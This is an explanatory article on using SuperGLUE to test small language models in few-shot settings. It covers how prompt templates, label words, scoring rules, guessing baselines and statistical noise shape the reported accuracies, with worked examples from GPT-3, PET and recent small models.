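# SuperGLUE as a few-shot test of small language models: how prompt wording and answer scoring change the reported accuracy

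## The benchmark and how a language model is given its tasks

SuperGLUE is a set of eight English language-understanding tasks that researchers from New York University, Facebook AI Research, the University of Washington and DeepMind released in 2019. Each task consists of short questions with known answers, such as whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. A system's score is roughly the percentage it gets right, averaged over the tasks. The benchmark was designed for systems trained on thousands of labelled examples, but since 2020 researchers have also used it to test what a language model can do with about 32 examples per task. Some of that work concerns small models, meaning those with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts). Scores in these newer tests depend on choices that the benchmark leaves open, such as how to word the question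 and how to turn the model's output into an answer.

### Why SuperGLUE exists

SuperGLUE's predecessor, GLUE, was a set of nine tasks with a single overall score, and it stayed useful for little more than a year. By early July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for human annotators. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress and put out a public call for harder tasks. They received about 30 proposals, discarded many for licensing trouble or awkward formats, and tested both human annotators and BERT, a leading model of the time, on the rest. They then dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT and tasks that people could not do without long training. They kept two GLUE tasks, RTE and a reworked version of the Winograd pronoun puzzles.

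The intended procedure was fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a task's labelled examples, changing its weights. For their main baseline, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on each full training set. It averaged 69.0, or 71.5 when they first trained it on related data, while their estimate of human performance was 89.8. Each task also has a development set, whose labels anyone can download, and a test set, whose labels are kept on a private server. Each user can submit results to the server at most six times a month, so most papers report results on the development set.

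The table below lists the tasks. Wang and colleagues rounded some of their item counts, so the counts here come from the dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The estimates of human performance come from Wang and colleagues, who took four from earlier papers and hired crowdworkers to obtain the others.

| Task | Question asked | Training / development items | Metric | Human estimate |
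|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to this question about a passage yes or no? | 9,427 / 3,270 | accuracy | 89.0 |
| CB | Does the text entail the statement, contradict it or leave it open? | 250 / 56 | macro-F1 / accuracy | 95.8 / 98.9 |
| COPA | Which of two alternatives is the cause (or effect) of the premise? | 400 / 100 | accuracy | 100 |
| MultiRC | Is this candidate answer to a question about a passage correct? | 27,243 / 4,848 | F1 over answers / exact match per question | 81.8 / 51.9 |
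| ReCoRD | Which name from a news article fills the gap in a sentence? | 100,730 / 10,000 | F1 / exact match | 91.7 / 91.3 |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 2,490 / 277 | accuracy | 93.6 |
| WiC | Does the word have the same sense in both sentences? | 5,428 / 638 | accuracy | 80.0 |
| WSC | Does the marked pronoun refer to the marked noun? | 554 / 104 | accuracy | 100 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds). Macro-F1 computes F1 for each label and averages the scores with equal weight, so the neutral label in CB counts as much as the others even though few items have it.

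Wang and colleagues gave all eight tasks the same weight because they saw no fair way to weight them differently. If a task has two metrics, its score is the mean of the two. The human estimate on MultiRC, for example, is (81.8 + 51.9) / 2, or 66.85, and the human average across the eight tasks is 89.8. Because the tasks have different numbers of items, individual items have very unequal weights. In the development set, one COPA item contributes up to an eighth of a point to the overall average, while one BoolQ item contributes less than a two-hundredth of a point.

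### One item from text to score

An item from WiC (Word-in-Context) shows how a language model is scored. The item gives the word "board" and two sentences, "Room and board." and "He nailed boards across the windows." The correct label is False because the word has different meanings, meals in the first sentence and planks in the second.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To present an item made up of a word, two sentences and a label, somebody therefore has to write a template, a fixed text with gaps for the parts of the item. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 and tested it on SuperGLUE. Their WiC template puts the two sentences first and continues, for this item, with "question: Is the word 'board'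 used in the same way in the two sentences ...". They also had to pick label words, which stand for the labels in the prompt, and for WiC they used "yes" for True and "no" for False.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" placed 32 solved examples from the training set before each item, all in the same template, with the right label word after "answer:". It drew the examples at random, and for WiC it made a new draw for every item. It used 32 because more would not reliably fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once.

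Now the model assigns its probabilities. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "yes" gets 0.30 and "no" gets 0.24, with the remaining 0.46 spread over words that are no use as answers. Rank classification compares only the permitted answers and takes the one with the highest probability. Here that is "yes", which stands for True, and the item counts as an error. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, write this step as a formula:

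q(y | x) = exp s(y | x) / Σ exp s(y′ | x)

Here x is the item, y is a label, and s(y | x) is the model's raw score for y's label word in the answer position. The sum runs over all permitted labels y′. Dividing by it excludes the scores of words that aren't labels, so 0.30 and 0.24 become 0.56 and 0.44. This doesn't change which answer scores higher, so the prediction stays the same.

Accuracy is then a matter of counting. GPT-3's 55.3 on the WiC development set corresponds to 353 correct items out of 638.

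SuperGLUE specifies the items, their labels and the metric. The experimenter decides the rest, including the prompt wording and the label words. For WiC, Schick and Schütze wrote three templates, while Brown and colleagues reported one. Two of Schick and Schütze's templates are plain questions, and the third imitates a dictionary entry: the word, then "Sense (1) (a)", the first sentence, a blank in brackets and the second sentence. Its label words are "b", for another example of the same sense, and "2", for a new sense. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead puts every task into one format, with a passage, a question and a proposed answer.

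Some of these options depend on the kind of model. The dictionary template has its blank in the middle. This suits a masked language model, which fills a gap using the text on both sides. GPT-3 works from left to right, so the answer has to come at the end.

A template can even change the type of task. In its official form, WSC is a yes-or-no task of deciding whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. Brown and colleagues instead had GPT-3 write out the noun and compared its text with the right answer, which is generation scoring. Schick and Schütze also treated WSC as a task of producing the noun. The resulting scores are still reported under the heading "WSC".

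The experimenter also chooses how many solved examples to show, which ones, and in what order. When the permitted answers differ in length, the experimenter must decide whether to correct for it, because a longer answer tends to have a lower total probability. Brown and colleagues compared probability per token on most tasks. They tried several phrasings for WiC, but none worked well. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% on the test set, no better than chance.

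### Zero-shot, in-context few-shot and few-shot fine-tuning

In a zero-shot test, the model gets the item in its template, perhaps with an instruction, but no solved examples. The procedure with 32 examples in the prompt is called in-context few-shot testing. It does not change the model's weights, and nothing carries over from one item to the next. In few-shot fine-tuning, the experimenter updates the weights using the labelled examples, often written in a template, and the prompt then contains only the item to be solved.

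Brown and colleagues call the in-context procedure "few-shot", and Schick and Schütze call it "priming". Both "few-shot" and "32 examples" can also describe fine-tuning on a handful of items, so results from the two procedures often appear in the same table.

Schick and Schütze's main results compare GPT-3, used in-context, with their own few-shot fine-tuning method, pattern-exploiting training (PET). PET's base model is ALBERT, a masked language model with 223 million parameters. For each template, they fine-tuned three copies of ALBERT on the 32 examples. They used all the copies together to label a large set of unlabelled items, and trained one final classifier on those labels. On the development sets, PET averaged 74.1 and GPT-3, which has 785 times as many parameters, averaged 73.2. A 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3, much closer to ALBERT in size, averaged 56.2.

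That result showed that a small model can get a good SuperGLUE score from few labels, but it is weaker as a comparison of models because so much else differed. PET changes the weights, combines several templates and uses unlabelled text. GPT-3 did none of this, but on most tasks it got a new set of 32 examples for every item, so over a whole development set it used far more labelled data than PET did. The number 32 also depends on what counts as an example. For MultiRC, Brown and colleagues counted questions, and one passage has about eleven of those on average. Schick and Schütze's 32 MultiRC examples come to more than 10,000 tokens, about five times GPT-3's input limit.

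In a small experiment, Schick and Schütze tested the effect of the setting alone by using one model, XLNet, both ways. With the 32 examples in the prompt, it got 56.3% accuracy on CB and 49.5% on RTE. With PET, it got 88.7% and 60.4%. This is one model on two tasks, and CB's development set has only 56 items, but the 32-point gap on CB is still about 18 of those items. Differences between scores in a table that mixes the settings may therefore come partly from the setting.

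Brown and colleagues print GPT-3's few-shot test average of 71.8 next to 69.0 for BERT, which had been fine-tuned on the full training sets, about 125,000 examples in all. They label the rows clearly, but later papers tend to drop the labels when they copy the numbers.

### FewGLUE

Schick and Schütze could not train PET on GPT-3's examples, because most tasks had no single set of examples and the sets for the other tasks were not available on request. So they created and published FewGLUE, which has 32 training examples for each of the eight tasks, drawn at random from SuperGLUE's training sets with a fixed random seed. It also includes up to 20,000 unlabelled items per task, which are training items with the labels removed. FewGLUE has no new test items, so anyone who trains on it still reports results on SuperGLUE's development or test sets.

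A fixed set lets two methods learn from the same examples. Schick and Schütze drew two further sets of 32 and found that PET's scores moved by several points on some tasks, enough to reverse a close comparison. A fixed set removes that variation from the comparison, but it also makes every result depend on one particular draw. The draw was random and did not balance the labels, so a rare label such as "neutral" in CB may have very few examples. The 32 examples are about an eighth of CB's training set, but only roughly three in ten thousand of ReCoRD's.

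### Who uses it now

SuperGLUE soon stopped being useful in its original role. By early January 2021 two systems, Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena, had passed the estimated human score, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. Gilbane, relaying Microsoft's announcement, reports a score of 90.3 for an ensemble of DeBERTa models, compared with 89.8 for humans. The DeBERTa model that Microsoft planned to release had 1.5 billion parameters, so it would count as a small model today. According to the results site CodeSOTA, active competition ended in 2022 with a top score of 91.3.

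Strong general-purpose models now come close to the human estimate without SuperGLUE training. Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models of 2025, zero-shot, letting it reason in writing before it answered. It averaged 86.4 on the seven tasks other than ReCoRD, about three points below the human estimate of 89.5 for the same tasks. Most of that gap comes from CB and WiC; on WiC the model scored 71.6, compared with 80.0 for people. On MultiRC it scored above the human estimate on both metrics. Heavier models have probably narrowed the gap since.

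Small models can also score this high if they are trained on the full training sets. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 86.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 87.5 when the training data also included explanations written by Gemini. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 77.3 without the explanations and 81.6 with them. Each score comes from a single run, so the gap of about one point for Llama-3.1-8B could easily be due to chance.

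In 2025 and 2026, SuperGLUE has therefore served mainly to test small models and fine-tuning methods that train only a tiny share of a model's weights or a few added ones. A typical example is *All You Need is One* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a single added vector per layer in four models of 220 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The method averaged 84.0 on the 770-million-parameter T5-Large and 67.5 on Llama-3.2-1B, so models of this size still have plenty of room to improve before they reach the human estimate. *Stabilizing the Dynamic Low-Rank Training* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used SuperGLUE to compare a compact fine-tuning method with competing methods on DeBERTa-v3. Pretraining research uses the benchmark too. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), which studies how much text a model should take in at once during training, uses it as an intermediate test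 between plain word prediction and question answering from memory.

Few of these averages can be compared with one another or with the human estimate of 89.8. Liu and colleagues used six tasks, without ReCoRD and WSC, and scored MultiRC by F1 alone, omitting the much stricter exact-match score. The human estimate is 90.3 when computed their way. They also tested on the official development sets, because the test labels are private, and held back a tenth of each training set for tuning.

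## What guessing scores, and how few test items there are

Wang and colleagues calculated the score a system would get on SuperGLUE by ignoring the items and always giving each task's most frequent label. This majority baseline averaged 47.1 on the test sets, more than half the human score.

The baseline differs from task to task because some labels are more common than others. Label shares also differ slightly between the test and development sets. The last two columns below are based on counts of the development labels.

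| Task (metric) | Majority baseline, test | Majority baseline, development | Labels in the development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 62.3 | 62.2 | 2,033 yes, 1,237 no |
| CB (macro-F1 / accuracy) | 21.7 / 48.4 | 22.2 / 50.0 | 28 contradiction, 23 entailment, 5 neutral |
| COPA (accuracy) | 50.0 | 55.0 | 55 first alternative, 45 second |
| MultiRC (F1 over answers / exact match) | 61.1 / 0.3 | 59.9 (F1 only) | 2,075 true, 2,773 false |
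| ReCoRD (F1 / exact match) | 33.4 / 32.5 | – | no fixed labels |
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.3 | 52.7 | 146 entailment, 131 not |
| WiC (accuracy) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 319 true, 319 false |
| WSC (accuracy) | 65.1 | 63.5 | 66 false, 38 true |

ReCoRD has no most frequent label because each article has its own list of names. Wang and colleagues instead guessed the name whose wording overlaps most with the other names on the list.

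Some trained systems fail to beat these numbers. On WSC, Wang and colleagues' BERT scored 64.3, just under the baseline of 65.1, and a much simpler system that averages word vectors scored exactly 65.1. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a contest for models trained on very little text, lists four systems at 0.61 on WSC. That is close to the score for always answering "false", so each of the four most likely gave the same answer to nearly every item. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers first tried zero-shot and in-context few-shot prompting on tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, but switched to fine-tuning because their own baseline models often scored at chance.

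### Leaning towards one answer

A model that takes nothing from the item need not give the same answer every time. Suppose it says "yes" with frequency q, whatever the question, and that a share p of the right answers are "yes". It is then right on p × q of the items by saying "yes" and on (1 − p) × (1 − q) by saying "no":

accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

On BoolQ's test set p is 0.623, so a guessing model's expected accuracy is 0.377 + 0.246q. A model that says "yes" 30% of the time scores 45.1, and one that says it 90% of the time scores 59.8. A prompt change that affects only the model's label bias (its tendency to favour one answer) can therefore move BoolQ accuracy between about 38 and 62. On WSC's development set the range is 36.5 to 63.5. RTE is almost balanced, so its range is only 47.3 to 52.7, and on WiC every value of q gives 50.

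Real models usually use some information from the item, but label bias still affects their accuracy. An example with invented numbers compares two BoolQ prompts. Under the first, the model says "yes" to 90% of the questions whose answer is yes and to 80% of those whose answer is no. Under the second, it says "yes" to 40% and 30%. Both prompts make the model ten points more likely to say "yes" when that is the correct answer, so it separates the two kinds of question about equally well. Yet its accuracy is 63.6% with the first prompt and 51.3% with the second. Averaging the accuracy on yes-questions with the accuracy on no-questions removes most of this effect. Both prompts then score 55%, and any model whose responses don't depend on the correct answer scores 50%. SuperGLUE's official metrics do not include that average.

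Knowing a question's topic doesn't help a guesser on BoolQ. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, sorted 200 questions by topic and found that "yes" was the more common answer in every category, from 54.5% for sports to 87.5% for events in fiction. BERT scored 64.5 when they fine-tuned it on the question alone and 66.7 on the passage alone, so a BoolQ score in the mid-sixties does not show that a model can connect the question to the passage.

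The choice of constant answer also affects the overall average. A system that always gave the rarer label on BoolQ and WSC, and "false" on MultiRC, would average about 36 on the test sets, compared with 47.1 for the majority baseline, which also ignores the input.

### F1 and exact match

The most frequent of CB's three labels accounts for 48.4% of the test set. A system that always gives this label has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.484 for it, so its F1 for that label is 2 × 0.484 / 1.484 = 0.652. Its F1 for each of the other two labels is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.652 / 3 = 0.217, or 21.7%.

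A system that never answers "neutral" cannot score above 66.7 macro-F1, because one of the three F1 values is zero. On the development set, it must also give the five neutral items other labels, which lowers the precision of those labels. Even if it got all 51 other items right, for an accuracy of 91.1, its macro-F1 would be at most 63.9.

This explains an odd pair of scores for GPT-3 on CB's development set, where its accuracy was 82.1 but its macro-F1 was only 57.2. That accuracy means it got 46 of the 56 items right and ten wrong. If the F1 for "neutral" is zero, the other two labels must average 57.2 × 3 / 2 = 85.8, which fits the accuracy well. A single correct "neutral" would have brought macro-F1 to at least 64, however the other errors fell, so GPT-3 got none of the five neutral items right. Its test set scores of 75.6 and 52.0 show the same pattern. Brown and colleagues described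 the 75.6 as "signs of life" on this task, which is reasonable for two of the three labels.

The five items also have a large effect on the overall average. If a system had missed all five, getting one right can raise the F1 for "neutral" from 0 to as much as 0.33, which raises macro-F1 by more than 11 points. Accuracy rises by 1.8 points. Averaged over the two metrics and then over the eight tasks, these gains add about 0.8 points to the SuperGLUE average.

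Schick and Schütze tested both PET and iPET, a variant that repeats the labelling and training over several rounds. On the development sets, iPET averaged 76.8 and PET 74.1. CB accounts for about 2.5 of the 2.7 points of difference. Its accuracy rose from 85.1 to 92.9, or roughly four items, while its macro-F1 rose from 59.4 to 92.4. The extra rounds evidently helped with the rare label, but the gain in the average depends mostly on a handful of items from one task. On the larger test set, which has 250 CB items, iPET led PET by 1.4 points.

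MultiRC's F1 is lopsided in a different way, because it is calculated only for the label "true". A system that answers "true" to everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of r, the share of answers that are true, so its F1 is 2r / (1 + r). The published score of 61.1 for this strategy implies that r is about 0.44. A system that answers "false" to everything scores 0, although it is right on 56% of the answers. A coin-flipper scores 2 × 0.44 × 0.5 / 0.94, or about 47. The word-vector system in Wang and colleagues' table scored 0.0, so it almost certainly answered "false" throughout.

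Exact match on MultiRC requires every candidate answer to a question to be judged correctly. With about five candidates per question, random guessing succeeds on roughly 3% of questions, since 0.5⁵ is about 0.03. Giving the same answer every time does even worse, scoring 0.3 for "true", because almost every question has both true and false candidates. If errors were independent, a system that judged 80% of candidates correctly would score only 33, close to GPT-3's 32.5 on the development set. A low exact-match score on MultiRC is therefore much weaker evidence of a poor system than the same score on RTE.

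### How much of a score is luck

The development sets contain a limited number of items, and another set of the same size would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score s (as a fraction) on n independent items that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

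For a model with 70% accuracy on CB, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 56) = 0.061, or 6.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side of the measured accuracy.

| Task | Development items | Value of one item, in points | Standard error at 70% accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 1.8 | 6.1 | ±12.0 |
| COPA | 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | ±9.0 |
| WSC | 104 | 1.0 | 4.5 | ±8.8 |
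| RTE | 277 | 0.4 | 2.8 | ±5.4 |
| WiC | 638 | 0.2 | 1.8 | ±3.6 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.03 | 0.8 | ±1.6 |

Rank classification gives the same result every time with the same prompt, but its scores still have an error because they depend on which questions are in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise, which repeating the test never reveals, from the noise of a model giving different answers to the same question, which rank classification doesn't have. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if both models are perfectly consistent, the number right has a standard deviation of 5 over different sets of 100 questions, so a lead of 2 means little. Somebody who cared only about those 100 questions could ignore this error, but claims about language understanding are meant to apply beyond the 56 items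 in CB.

GPT-3's CB accuracy was 82.1 on the development set and 75.6 on the test set, a gap of 6.5 points for the same model and method. The standard error of that gap is about 5.8 points, so chance could easily have produced it. Brown and colleagues warned that their development scores were not directly comparable with other systems' test scores.

The usual formula is also less reliable on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. At a perfect score the formula gives an error of zero, which is plainly wrong for a set of 100 COPA items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that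 would make the observed score unsurprising. For GPT-3's 46 out of 56 on CB, the Wilson interval runs from about 70% to 90%, while the usual formula gives 72% to 92%. The difference is modest here, and both intervals are wide. Macro-F1 needs separate treatment because it isn't an average over items. For F1, they simulate plausible counts of hits and misses and compute the score from each.

MultiRC's 4,848 candidate answers belong to only 83 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its answers wrong. If the answers on each passage were either all right or all wrong, the standard error at 70% accuracy would be 5.0 points, compared with 0.7 if they were independent. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for how strongly errors within a group are correlated. On three other benchmarks with grouped questions,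 the corrected standard error was 1.1 to 3.05 times the uncorrected one.

The standard error of the SuperGLUE average is the square root of the sum of the eight tasks' squared standard errors, divided by eight. With GPT-3's development scores, CB's accuracy error standing in for its macro-F1 error, and a guess of 1.5 points for MultiRC's error, the sum is about 65 and the standard error is √65 / 8, or about 1.0 point. A model that scores nearer 70 on every task has an error of about 1.2. In GPT-3's case, CB and WSC, which have 160 items between them, account for about two thirds of the sum, and BoolQ, which has 3,270, accounts for less than 1%, so adding more BoolQ questions would barely make the average more precise. These errors include only variation from the test items, and other sources, such as different training examples, add more.

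Part of the noise comes from the scoring rule. Rank classification counts an item as right whether the correct label wins by 0.51 to 0.49 or by 0.99 to 0.01. If the score were instead the probability the model gives the correct label, a near-tie would earn about half a point. In Miller's example, where these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to right or wrong triples the variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large. But the probability score is a different measure from accuracy, and few SuperGLUE results use it.

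### Comparing two models on the same items

The standard errors of two models' scores are a poor guide to the uncertainty in the difference between them, because both models usually answer the same items. Some items are easy for almost any model and others are hard for all of them. This variation in difficulty makes each score uncertain, but its effect largely cancels out when the two scores are compared.

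Suppose two hypothetical models take RTE's 277 development items, and model A gets 180 right (65.0%) while model B gets 166 right (59.9%). If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.87² + 2.94²) = 4.1 points. The 5.1-point difference is only 1.2 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 22% of the time (p = 0.22).

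McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one model gets right, because the two models score the same on the rest. If models A and B were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to go to either model, like a coin toss. Suppose there are 30 such items, and A gets 22 right and B gets the other 8, so A's total is 14 items higher. Thirty coin tosses split 22 to 8 or more unevenly only 1.6% of the time, so there is good evidence that A is better.

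If the models instead disagree on 90 items, and A alone is right on 52 and B alone on 38, the accuracies are still 65.0 and 59.9, but p is about 0.17. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the two accuracies alone. That requires each model's result on every item, which most papers do not print.

The test cannot reach the conventional 5% level unless one model leads by at least six items. If all the disagreements favour one model, five of them give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.03. Six items are 10.7 points on CB, 6 on COPA and 2.2 on RTE. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports an example with 20 items. After a change of prompt, the model Fable 5.1 correctly rejected 18 flawed problems, up from 15. It gained four items and lost one, so the apparent 15-point improvement had p = 0.38.

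For published tables without item-level results, Wang offers a rule of thumb, drawn from comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score on many benchmarks. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, this lowers the difference needed for significance at 50% accuracy from 11 points to 8. If the rule carries over to SuperGLUE, the last column of the table above gives the lead needed for significance on each task, such as about 12 points on CB and 5 on RTE. The average would need a lead of about 2 points. PET's 0.9-point lead over GPT-3 falls well short of that, but its 18-point lead over the 350-million-parameter version far exceeds it.

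Pairing helps less when the models' errors overlap less. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 percentage points to 1.3, and five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly whether or not the test was paired.

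The number of comparisons mattered more. With 15 tests at the 5% level, some will probably come out significant by chance, and after a correction for this, only three of the five differences remained significant. Likewise, comparing two equally good models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks at the 5% level gives a chance of 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, of finding a "significant" difference on at least one task.

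Miller also calculates how many items a test needs. He finds that it takes 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five at the 5% level, and advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. His example assumes that the score is a probability. If answers are instead scored right or wrong and the two models disagree on a fifth of the items, the same formula gives about 1,740. Of the six tasks in the table above, only BoolQ has that many items.

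## Published scores of small models set against guessing

A published score table records how models did with one team's prompts, examples and scoring rule. Because nobody varied those choices, the table can't show how much each one contributed. A reader can still subtract the score expected from guessing to see how far above chance the models scored. For the smallest models on SuperGLUE, nearly all of that margin comes from two of the eight tasks.

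### GPT-3 from 125 million to 175 billion parameters

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and tested each with 32 solved examples in the prompt. They used the same templates for every size, so the effect of size is easier to isolate here than in most comparisons between models. The table below gives the development-set scores for four of the sizes, as listed by Schick and Schütze. For CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD, it shows the mean of the two metrics. The number in brackets is the difference from the majority baseline.

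| Task | Majority baseline | 125M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.2 | 43.1 (−19.1) | 64.1 (+1.9) | 70.0 (+7.8) | 77.5 (+15.3) |
| CB | 36.1 | 34.5 (−1.6) | 59.0 (+22.9) | 52.7 (+16.6) | 69.7 (+33.6) |
| COPA | 55.0 | 67.0 (+12.0) | 77.0 (+22.0) | 83.0 (+28.0) | 92.0 (+37.0) |
| MultiRC | 30.1 | 25.6 (−4.5) | 43.1 (+13.0) | 45.1 (+15.0) | 53.7 (+23.6) |
| ReCoRD | 33.0 | 70.3 (+37.3) | 83.6 (+50.6) | 88.4 (+55.4) | 89.6 (+56.6) |
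| RTE | 52.7 | 52.3 (−0.4) | 50.9 (−1.8) | 49.5 (−3.2) | 72.9 (+20.2) |
| WiC | 50.0 | 49.8 (−0.2) | 53.0 (+3.0) | 53.1 (+3.1) | 55.3 (+5.3) |
| WSC | 63.5 | 58.7 (−4.8) | 49.0 (−14.5) | 67.3 (+3.8) | 75.0 (+11.5) |
| Average | 47.8 | 50.1 (+2.3) | 60.0 (+12.2) | 63.6 (+15.8) | 73.2 (+25.4) |

The published baseline average of 47.1 is for the test sets. Using the development labels raises it to 47.8, mainly because always choosing the first alternative on COPA scores 55 on the development set and 50 on the test set. The 47.8 still uses the test-set scores for all of ReCoRD and for exact match on MultiRC, which is 0.3.

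The 125-million-parameter model beats the baseline by 2.3 points. ReCoRD and COPA add 6.2 points to its average, and the other six tasks, where it scores below the baseline, subtract 3.8. BoolQ accounts for most of that loss. The model scores 43.1 on BoolQ, which is also the expected score for a model that ignored the question and said "yes" 22% of the time, so label bias alone could explain the result. On each of RTE and WiC, the model gets one fewer item right than the baseline.

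In ReCoRD and COPA, the answer options are pieces of ordinary text (a name in a sentence, or a clause that follows "because"), and the model only has to give the right one a higher probability than the others. This is close to what pretraining teaches. Most of the other tasks require the model to connect a judgement about the text with a label word such as "yes". Task training added little to the ReCoRD score of ALBERT, the model that Schick and Schütze used, which got 84.7% accuracy with no task training and 86.0% after training on 32 examples.

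Scores rise with model size much more reliably on some tasks than on others. ReCoRD scores rise with every increase in size, and COPA, BoolQ and MultiRC scores rise overall, with small drops. RTE shows no trend among the models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, which score 52.3, 48.4, 46.9, 50.9, 56.3 and 49.5 in order of size. Brown and colleagues judged that only the 175-billion-parameter model did convincingly better than random on RTE. That may be a little strict, since the 13-billion-parameter model scored 60.6, which is 22 more correct items than the baseline.

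GPT-3's WSC score also goes up and down as the model grows, from 58.7 at the smallest size to 49.0 at 1.3 billion parameters and 67.3 at 6.7 billion. With only 104 items, each score has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The guessing baseline is also less comparable here, because it is for the official yes-or-no form of the task, whereas GPT-3 had to write out the noun.

WiC scores range from 49.8 to 55.3. The two highest belong to the 350-million-parameter model (55.0) and the largest model (55.3), but the largest scored only 49.4 on the test set. A 1,400-fold increase in size therefore produced almost no improvement on this task.

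These uneven tasks can also give a smaller model a higher average than a larger one. The 2.7-billion-parameter model averages 64.3, slightly more than the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 63.6. The larger model scores 6.8 points lower on RTE and 4.2 lower on CB, which together have 333 items, but it matches or beats the smaller model on ReCoRD and COPA.

### A 223-million-parameter model against GPT-3

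Schick and Schütze base their claim that a small model can match GPT-3 on the averages already given: 74.1 for ALBERT with PET, 76.8 for ALBERT with iterated PET, and 73.2 for GPT-3. On the test sets, PET scored 74.0 and GPT-3 scored 71.8. On the development sets, PET did better than GPT-3 on five tasks and worse on RTE, WiC and ReCoRD.

Besides the differences in weight updates, unlabelled text and number of templates, ALBERT reads in both directions. Some of Schick and Schütze's other results show which of these differences mattered.

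ALBERT did much better with both training and templates than with either alone. With templates but no training, it got 33.5% accuracy on CB and 55.0% on RTE. When it trained on the 32 examples without templates, it got 60.7% and 50.2%. PET, which combines the two, reached 85.1% and 69.8%.

The unlabelled text turned out to be unnecessary. When the fine-tuned copies of ALBERT vote directly, they average 68.0 on CB, RTE and MultiRC, compared with 66.6 for the final classifier. But voting means running many copies. BoolQ has six combinations of template and label words, with three copies for each, so every question is run through 18 models.

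The choice of base model also made a large difference. With PET but without the final classifier, ALBERT averaged 71.8 on those three tasks. RoBERTa, another masked language model, with 355 million parameters, averaged 63.7, and GPT-2, a left-to-right model with 345 million, averaged 52.0. The 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3, also a left-to-right model, averaged 44.0 with examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-2 therefore scored 8 points higher than a GPT-3 model of nearly equal size, and almost all of that lead came from CB. On RTE both were at chance, with 47.7 for GPT-2 and 48.4 for GPT-3.

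Schick and Schütze showed that one well-chosen small model, ALBERT, can match GPT-3's average on SuperGLUE with few labels, but not that small models in general can. They picked ALBERT because it was the best masked language model on SuperGLUE when trained on the full training sets, which they could not have learned from 32 examples. ALBERT also reuses the same weights in all its layers, so its parameter count understates how much computation it does. Even ALBERT scored only 52.4 on WiC.

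### Score tables from 2025 and 2026

Recent tables mostly report scores from zero-shot tests or from fine-tuning on larger training sets, and in-context few-shot scores have become rare. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) has the widest zero-shot table, covering 23 models, 16 of them with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The models were tested with the LM Evaluation Harness, a software package with ready-made prompt templates and scoring rules.

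The smallest of them, SmolLM2-135M, performs much like GPT-3's smallest version from five years earlier. It scores 69.0 on COPA and 70.7 on ReCoRD, where the GPT-3 model scored 67.0 and 70.3, and it is at chance on RTE (49.5) and WiC (50.3). Its BoolQ score is higher, at 60.3, but still below the baseline. SmolLM2-135M was tested without any examples in the prompt, so its scores are only roughly comparable with the GPT-3 model's.

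Scores on BoolQ and RTE are higher among the larger of the small models. On BoolQ, the five smallest models score between 60.3 and 64.0, within two points of the baseline, and the other eleven score between 71.5 and 84.7. Size explains only part of this difference, since OLMo-2-1B, with 1.48 billion parameters, scores 63.1, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 1.54 billion, scores 72.9. On RTE, eleven of the 16 models beat the baseline by more than the 95% margin of about six points, and Qwen2.5-7B reaches 81.6.

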